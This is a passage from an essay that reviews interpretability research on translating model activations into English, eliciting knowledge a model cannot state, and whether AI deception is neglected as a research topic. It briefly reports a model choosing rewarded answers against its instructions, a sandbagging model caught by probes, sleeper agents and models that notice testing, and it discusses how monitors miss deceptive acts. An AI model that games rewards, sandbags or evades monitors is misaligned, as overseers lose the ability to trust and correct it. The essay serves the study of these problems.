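Even ordinary reasoning can bypass the words in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Models can also break lines at about the right length without any number appearing in the lens, although they must be tracking the length somehow. Gurnee and colleagues call such processing automatic and warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the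 lens in the same way. Superhuman skill might also bypass it, since AlphaZero's skill came entirely from practice and never involved words.

### Translating activations into English

Other methods produce whole descriptions of a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations, and report that these "oracles" match or beat earlier interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. But in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out that researchers can train such a system only on activations whose contents they can find out, and they have no such data for superhuman knowledge.

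The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, avoids this requirement, because training only rewards one copy of the model for descriptions from which another copy can rebuild the activation. The usual score is

1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

so 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nobody has to say what the right description is. (Both copies do start by learning from summaries of text that Claude wrote, which may bias the descriptions towards things Claude would notice.)

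Researchers still need known answers to check the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly used tests they had designed to have known answers, and they note that a language model with access to the original text would probably do well on all of them. They also measured how often the descriptions made false claims, but only for claims about the text, such as whether it mentions a certain king, so those results don't show how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's reasoning.

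The researchers had no known answer for one property, whether Claude Opus 4.6 believed that it was in a test. Instead, they changed things that should make that belief stronger or weaker and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For example, they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, and mentions of testing fell or stayed level in all 11. This approach is sensible, but it depends on people knowing what makes a test look artificial, and nobody knows what should strengthen a concept that no human has.

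Another check may be more useful for superhuman reasoning, because a person could run it without being able to judge whether the model's answer was right. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a line in its instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers much more often. A person running this check would only need a description clear enough to predict what the edit would do. So far, the researchers have tried such edits on rewards and rhymes, which anyone can understand.

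### Knowledge that a model cannot state

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to eliciting latent knowledge from a language model, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. They phrased each question in 32 ways, and for almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations therefore seem to contain information that it couldn't report when asked directly.

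People supervising a superhuman model would be in a similar position, with access to the text but not to what the model inferred from it. The experiment resembles Google DeepMind's proposal to let only a weaker model read a stronger one's outputs. But Bazzani and Mossing already had the right answers, which were ordinary categories, perhaps "under 20" or "Japanese". Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better from the text alone than Qwen with the descriptions. So Qwen could not report the knowledge, but it was not beyond people or better models.

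Other parts of the same study show why descriptions would be hard to check or correct without known answers. In a test on mathematics problems, a language model judged whether a description mentioned a plausible technique. If the audited model had invented a new technique, the judge might well have marked a correct description as wrong. Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by rewarding statements that a judge could verify from the text. This method can't directly correct a claim that no judge can verify.

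With longer training, descriptions became less useful for dating books and identifying mathematical techniques, even while the reconstruction score kept improving. Developers could notice this only because they already had the correct answers. If the knowledge were superhuman, they would not have those answers, and they might see the score rise and conclude that the descriptions were getting better.

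### Whether the descriptions reveal the model's reasoning

A description that allows an activation to be reconstructed well may not explain anything about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same criticism in its title.

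The describing model may also just be recovering the prompt and commenting on it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that activations contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt. As in the Mythos Preview case, a clever description of a superhuman model's activations could just be the describer's own guess.

Researchers can test this objection by training secrets into models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. When three models with different secrets read the same text, the tool gave a different answer for each, so it can't have been relying on the text alone. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word from most such models by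 describing how their activations differed from the original model's.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* argues that, under its definitions, secrets of this kind are the only case in which reading activations can beat reading the transcript. In practice, superhuman knowledge might be another, because human readers couldn't work it out from the transcript. But readers may not recognise an unfamiliar idea as easily as they would a secret word, and the tool may fail to express it at all. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, so information missing from an oracle's output may still be in the activation.

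### An estimate of the number of studies

At least 11 papers describe methods that translate activations into language. Three searches of a preprint server returned nine of them, dated from September 2025 to November 2026. The other two, by Gurnee and colleagues and by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, were published on Anthropic's site. The searches will have missed papers that use other terms.

| What the work concerns | Studies | How researchers know the right answer |
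|---|---|---|
| Superhuman ability in a narrow domain | 1 (Schut and colleagues) | AlphaZero's choice of move, which its strength at chess makes credible |
| Ordinary knowledge or reasoning that a model doesn't state | At least 11 | Mostly from facts, labels or secrets that they already had |
| Reasoning in a general-purpose model that experts can't check | 0 of these 12 | They don't |

The searches didn't cover models of chess or of proteins and other scientific subjects, so the 1 in the first row is an example rather than a count. These figures also can't show what share of interpretability research addresses superhuman cognition, because they cover only one family of methods and a few well-known studies.

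Of the 12, only the AlphaZero study appears to have tested knowledge beyond the researchers' own. The closest example in the work on language models used the Jacobian lens to show Sonnet 4.5 identifying a protein's function from its raw sequence. Few people could do that by eye, but biologists can check the answer. Christiano and colleagues' report analyses the threat itself but doesn't test a tool on a model whose knowledge exceeds ours.

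On the four levels of contact, the AlphaZero study is a stand-in test for superhuman cognition. Most of the other 11 studies would count as stand-in tests for deception or hidden goals, if they count at all. Labelling them "superhuman cognition" because they examine reasoning that a model does not write out would make the problem look much better studied than it is.

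## Does a small share of papers mean that a problem is neglected?

A problem is neglected if it gets less work than it should, so we can't tell whether a 2% share of papers means neglect without some idea of what the share should be. A simple model shows what the right share depends on.

### A model of the right share

Suppose that effort x on a problem produces a benefit of

w · log(x)

where w, the problem's weight, reflects how much good each doubling of effort does. The logarithm means that going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. One more researcher adds about w / x, which shrinks as more people join.

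A funder with a fixed number of researchers should move them from problems where w / x is low to problems where it is high, until it is the same everywhere. At that point the effort on each problem is proportional to its weight, so

best share = w / (sum of all weights)

The table applies this to an invented field of 100 researchers, 2 of whom work on deception. The other 98 are divided among the remaining problems in proportion to their weights.

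| Deception's share of the total weight | Best number of researchers on deception | Good done by one more researcher on deception, compared with elsewhere | Growth of the whole field that would do as much good as correcting the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | Half as much | 0.3% |
| 2% | 2 | The same | 0% |
| 5% | 5 | 2.6 times as much | 1.6% |
| 10% | 10 | 5.4 times as much | 9% |
| 30% | 30 | 21 times as much | 78% |

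A 2% share of papers is exactly right if deception has 2% of the weight and far too low if it has 30%. If it has 5%, the share is also too low, but correcting it would do no more good than adding one or two researchers to the field. Small departures from the best share therefore hardly matter, and anyone who claims that deception is neglected needs to show that its weight is several times its share.

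A problem that threatens everyone can still have a low weight if doubling the research on it would barely reduce the danger. For interpretability research, the weight also depends on whether looking inside the model is a good way to deal with the problem. Two people can therefore agree on how bad a deceptive AI would be but disagree about how many interpretability papers should address it. They may also disagree about whose harm matters most.

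People who use the model do at least have to state their assumptions. Under it, anyone who thinks 2% of papers is enough for deception must believe that doubling the work on deception would do only a fiftieth as much good as doubling the work on everything.

### Whether returns are logarithmic

If nobody knows whether a problem will take 10 person-years or 10,000, it is about as likely to need between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds roughly the same chance of success, so the chance of success grows roughly with the logarithm of effort. In *Part 4* of a series on prioritising research, Cotton-Barratt (2015) extends this reasoning from single problems to whole fields.

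The assumption can fail. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable 1,000 units of work. The first few hundred units achieve nothing, because nobody can finish the task with fewer than 1,000. Returns can also fall off faster than logarithmically. According to *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, this happens when some lines of inquiry are vastly more promising than others and researchers can roughly tell which. They try the best ones first, and total progress approaches a ceiling. The best shares would then be more even than the weights.

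Interpretability may also have a threshold below which it is of little use. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) argued against the field's reasons for expecting to reduce risk. In a reply, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that mechanistic interpretability "probably has to succeed very ambitiously to be useful". He meant that researchers should be able to explain about 90% of what training had put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. He estimated that the full explanation of a trillion-parameter model would run to at least 200,000 pages.

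If Greenblatt is right, going from 2 researchers to 5 might achieve nothing, and a funder should either invest heavily or stay out. But he was talking only about work that builds up from neurons and circuits. He thought higher-level methods had a clearer route to being useful, so the logarithmic model probably suits deception probes better than it suits complete reverse engineering.

### Work that companies keep private

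A count may be low because companies don't publish all of their work. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons. Safety research can also make a company's products more capable, so publishing it may help competitors or foreign governments. Or staff may not want the trouble of writing a paper.

Secrecy doesn't explain a shortage of interpretability papers very well. Delaney and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, unlike some research on attacks, which could teach people how to defeat a company's defences. A deception monitor in daily use might be an exception, because its owner would have reason to hide the details from anyone trying to evade it. But outsiders can't check private work or build on it, so secret successes wouldn't address a lack of public evidence that deception detectors work.

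To account for unpublished research, Delaney and colleagues also considered in 2024 what companies stood to gain from each type of safety work. They judged the incentives for interpretability to be mixed. Customers would hardly notice progress, though it might attract technical staff. Several governments were considering rules that would require explanations of automated decisions. These rules would favour companies that understood their models, but companies might also fear that better tools would bring the rules sooner. Understanding models could also help companies design better ones, but nobody could say in advance how.

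Companies had less reason to study how to curb power-seeking, because the planning and persistence that make an AI agent dangerous also make it worth selling. Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to progress slowly without outside help: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and systems designed to be safe from the start. That now looks too pessimistic for model organisms, since Anthropic published its hidden-objective audit the following year. The forecast may have been too pessimistic because the analysis deliberately left out the values of companies' staff and leaders, which may have mattered more than commercial incentives.

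### Tools that name no threat

Some papers that don't mention any danger describe tools that other researchers may later use to address one. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher who replied to Charbel-Raphaël, argued that nobody can justify a breakthrough in advance by its applications. He asked readers to imagine listing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was.

In the same discussion, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described interpretability as a bet on giving alignment researchers new abilities. For example, if a tool could verify what a model was thinking about, two models in a debate could challenge each other's hidden reasoning as well as their stated arguments. Shah doesn't usually plan his research backwards from such uses, because he thinks it is very hard to predict which will become possible.

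The allocation model can include tools. If doubling the work on tools helps every problem as much as doubling the work aimed directly at that problem, tools should get half of all effort, and direct work on a problem with 30% of the weight should get 15% instead of 30%. For 2% to be the right share, doubling the work on tools would have to help each problem 14 times as much as doubling the direct work. Work on tools therefore justifies a fairly low share more easily than a tiny one.

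It is also hard to predict how a tool will be used. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which the field's discoveries led to practical improvements. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, led to better designs for another type of language model. These cases support Ngo's point about unpredictable benefits, but the improvements were in performance rather than safety.

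### Threats that other methods may handle better

Having few interpretability papers on deception would be no loss if other methods worked better. Charbel-Raphaël argued in 2023 that other methods were better for almost everything people hoped to do with interpretability.

On deception, he cited Evan Hubinger's eight-level scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels would help, and he put the field at level two. He also borrowed Hubinger's point that a model might have no deceptive plan to find until it had an opportunity to use one, much as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for being lost in a jungle. He did not think researchers could judge a feature to be dangerous in isolation, because a feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a system that is merely good at recognising guns. He expected that if a company ever discovered that its model was deceptive,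 it would do so by ordinary prompting.

Charbel-Raphaël preferred to prevent the problem by steering developers towards models that reason in readable English and by slowing AI development. He also thought interpretability attracted too many newcomers. At one training programme in 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were about it. On his view, a shortage of interpretability papers on deception could be good news if the researchers who might have written them were studying deception in better ways.

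He later went back through the essay and rated his own claims. The table gives a selection.

| Claim in 2023 | Later confidence that it was right | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability is not a good predictor of future systems | Over 90% | It still hadn't made reliable predictions |
| Other methods usually do the job better | 30% to 70% | Still basically true, but it might not stay true |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30% to 70% | Too strong, though auditing without interpretability was much simpler |
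| Researchers won't manage to list all of a model's features | 30% to 70% | Sparse autoencoders worked surprisingly well but missed a lot |
| Successful interpretability would also advance AI capabilities | 10% to 30% | It hadn't advanced them significantly |
| Useful findings would be too dangerous to publish | Under 10% | They probably wouldn't advance capabilities much |

Charbel-Raphaël had become more optimistic about what interpretability could achieve, partly because simple probes had detected sleeper agents, and he admitted that he had undervalued understanding for its own sake. But he kept the same priorities. Later audits give those priorities some support, since just talking to the model often worked as well as using interpretability tools, or better.

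Nanda reached a similar conclusion after changing his mind. He used to believe that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards against deceptive AI, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He now argues that it will not, because tools that leave part of a model unexplained can't rule out deception. He is just as doubtful about methods that rely on a model's outputs, because a model may notice that it is being tested. But he objects when people dismiss those methods as unreliable and don't hold interpretability to the same standard.

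He still wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect defences. Suppose a monitor that reads transcripts misses 10% of deceptive acts and a probe misses 50%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 5% of the acts get past both. If the probe catches only acts that the monitor already catches, 10% still get through. A weak tool can therefore be worth having, but only if it catches cases that the others miss. The probes that flagged a sandbagging model whose transcripts looked innocent are a promising but shaky example.

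Within the portfolio, Nanda ranks interpretability below monitoring a model's written reasoning, which he thinks is an easier way to make progress. If future models stop reasoning in words, monitoring would become much less useful, and the right share for interpretability would rise.

### When a count overstates the work

Counting papers can also make a problem look better studied than it is, most obviously when the count includes papers that mention a threat only as motivation. A single sentence about deceptive AI is enough to make an ordinary result sound more important.

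Charbel-Raphaël suspected in 2023 that some safety research, in interpretability and elsewhere, existed mainly to make large companies' work on capabilities look legitimate. He still leaned towards this view in his later review, but gave no measurement of how common such research was.

A second difficulty is that the same work can improve both safety and performance. Delaney and colleagues say there is no clear boundary between the two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots much more helpful. Charbel-Raphaël gives an example from interpretability, the logit lens, which reads a model's unfinished prediction from its middle layers. He found a very similar method in a paper on making models run faster, but no such method in a working system for catching deception.

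Companies would probably pay for many such papers even if they cared only about their products. The papers may still belong in a count of safety research, but a funder looking for neglected problems should give them less credit than work that nobody would do without a concern for safety.

### Hard problems and tractable ones

Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme favours problems on which researchers can measure their progress. Critics say this leads it to choose tractable problems and abandon the hardest ones, such as showing that a well-behaved model has no hidden goal. They also doubt that working backwards from a desired use produces important science. Darwin could not have predicted how the theory of evolution would change the world, and he would have done worse if he had considered only projects likely to prove useful within ten years.

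Another objection is that pragmatic work is judged unfairly, because examining a model's internals takes extra effort and the result still has to beat simple methods such as prompting. A project that teaches researchers something real about a model may be dropped because prompting works better. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for continuing to seek full understanding. It points to progress on circuits that are simpler and match the model's behaviour more faithfully, and it calls reports of the ambitious programme's death "greatly exaggerated".

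Nanda's team concedes much of this. It accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants some of the field to continue it, though its members disagree about how much. But many researchers enjoy curiosity-driven work most, and the team expects it to attract more people than it should, so it would send the next researcher to practical tasks. The team also believes that AI can go well without anyone reaching a near-complete understanding of a model. Shah adds that practical tasks test researchers' understanding, because a team that has misunderstood its model will fail at them.

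This is good advice for most individual researchers, but less convincing as a plan for the whole field. If every team puts its next person on a tractable problem, nobody may be left to work on the hardest one. Tractability also depends partly on past effort. Toxicity and refusal are easy to study partly because earlier researchers built the datasets and tests. A problem that nobody works on will keep looking intractable even if it isn't.

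### Harm to people now

The opposite complaint is that safety research neglects the people AI already harms. Silva finds that 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The safety figure stayed at about 11% while the number of papers grew more than thirtyfold.

Silva also argues that safety researchers collect the wrong kind of evidence for detecting such harm. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, while around 1% study people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audit a system. Researchers have often used these rarer kinds of evidence to document harm to Black communities. For example, a benchmark score would not have shown that a hospital's algorithm was referring too few Black patients for care.

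Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give each risk. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva replies that racism against Black people has itself been catastrophic, and that AI companies often decide what counts as a catastrophe. Most of their safety frameworks set no threshold at which discrimination would trigger safeguards, though Silva names NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. Because the frameworks influence which evaluations people build, Silva expects them to influence which research gets funded and published too.

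Silva's side can answer Tegmark better with the allocation model than by comparing severity. Someone can believe that extinction would be incomparably worse than a biased algorithm and still give the algorithm a lot of weight, because its harm is certain, researchers know how to find it, and more work might well reduce it. But someone who thinks that research can lower the risk of extinction even slightly may decide that this outweighs everything else.

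The codebook behind Silva's figures puts most research on social bias under ethics, so safety papers were bound to include less of it. Silva acknowledges this and also recorded how each abstract described racial harm, whichever field the paper was in. Only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race used the vocabulary of safety. That shows a real separation between the fields, but it doesn't show that AI research as a whole neglects present harms. Over the six years, the sample contains almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers.

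Silva's concern is partly about the trend. Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, and led by 1,255 to 836 at the general machine learning and language conferences. If companies and governments listen mainly to safety researchers, ethics researchers could publish many papers and still have little effect. This is plausible, but counting papers can't show who has influence.

For interpretability, the most relevant gap may be in explanations for the people AI systems affect. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm needs to know why, and whether the decision was wrong. Only 31 of the 4,226 ethics papers are mainly about such explanations. The true number is probably higher, because Silva counts papers on explanation methods for narrow models separately, though many of those are written for engineers.

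Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make a related complaint. They argue that describing AI safety as a project to prevent extinction shuts out researchers with other concerns, misleads the public about what the field does, and creates resistance to safety measures among people who find extinction unlikely. Unlike Silva, they find a great deal of safety research on present-day problems. The two findings are compatible, because a problem with today's systems doesn't necessarily harm anyone in particular. For example, a paper on training a classifier with noisy data is about current technology, but it may never mention anyone the classifier could hurt.

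People worried about present harms can gain researchers without taking them from people worried about deceptive AI. If each concern has 30% of the weight and 2% of the papers, both get far too little research, and the additional researchers would have to come from the topics of the other 96%. Much of that 96% may be work on general tools, which both groups also need. A team looking for the influence of race in a hospital's model and a team looking for a hidden goal may well use the same probes.
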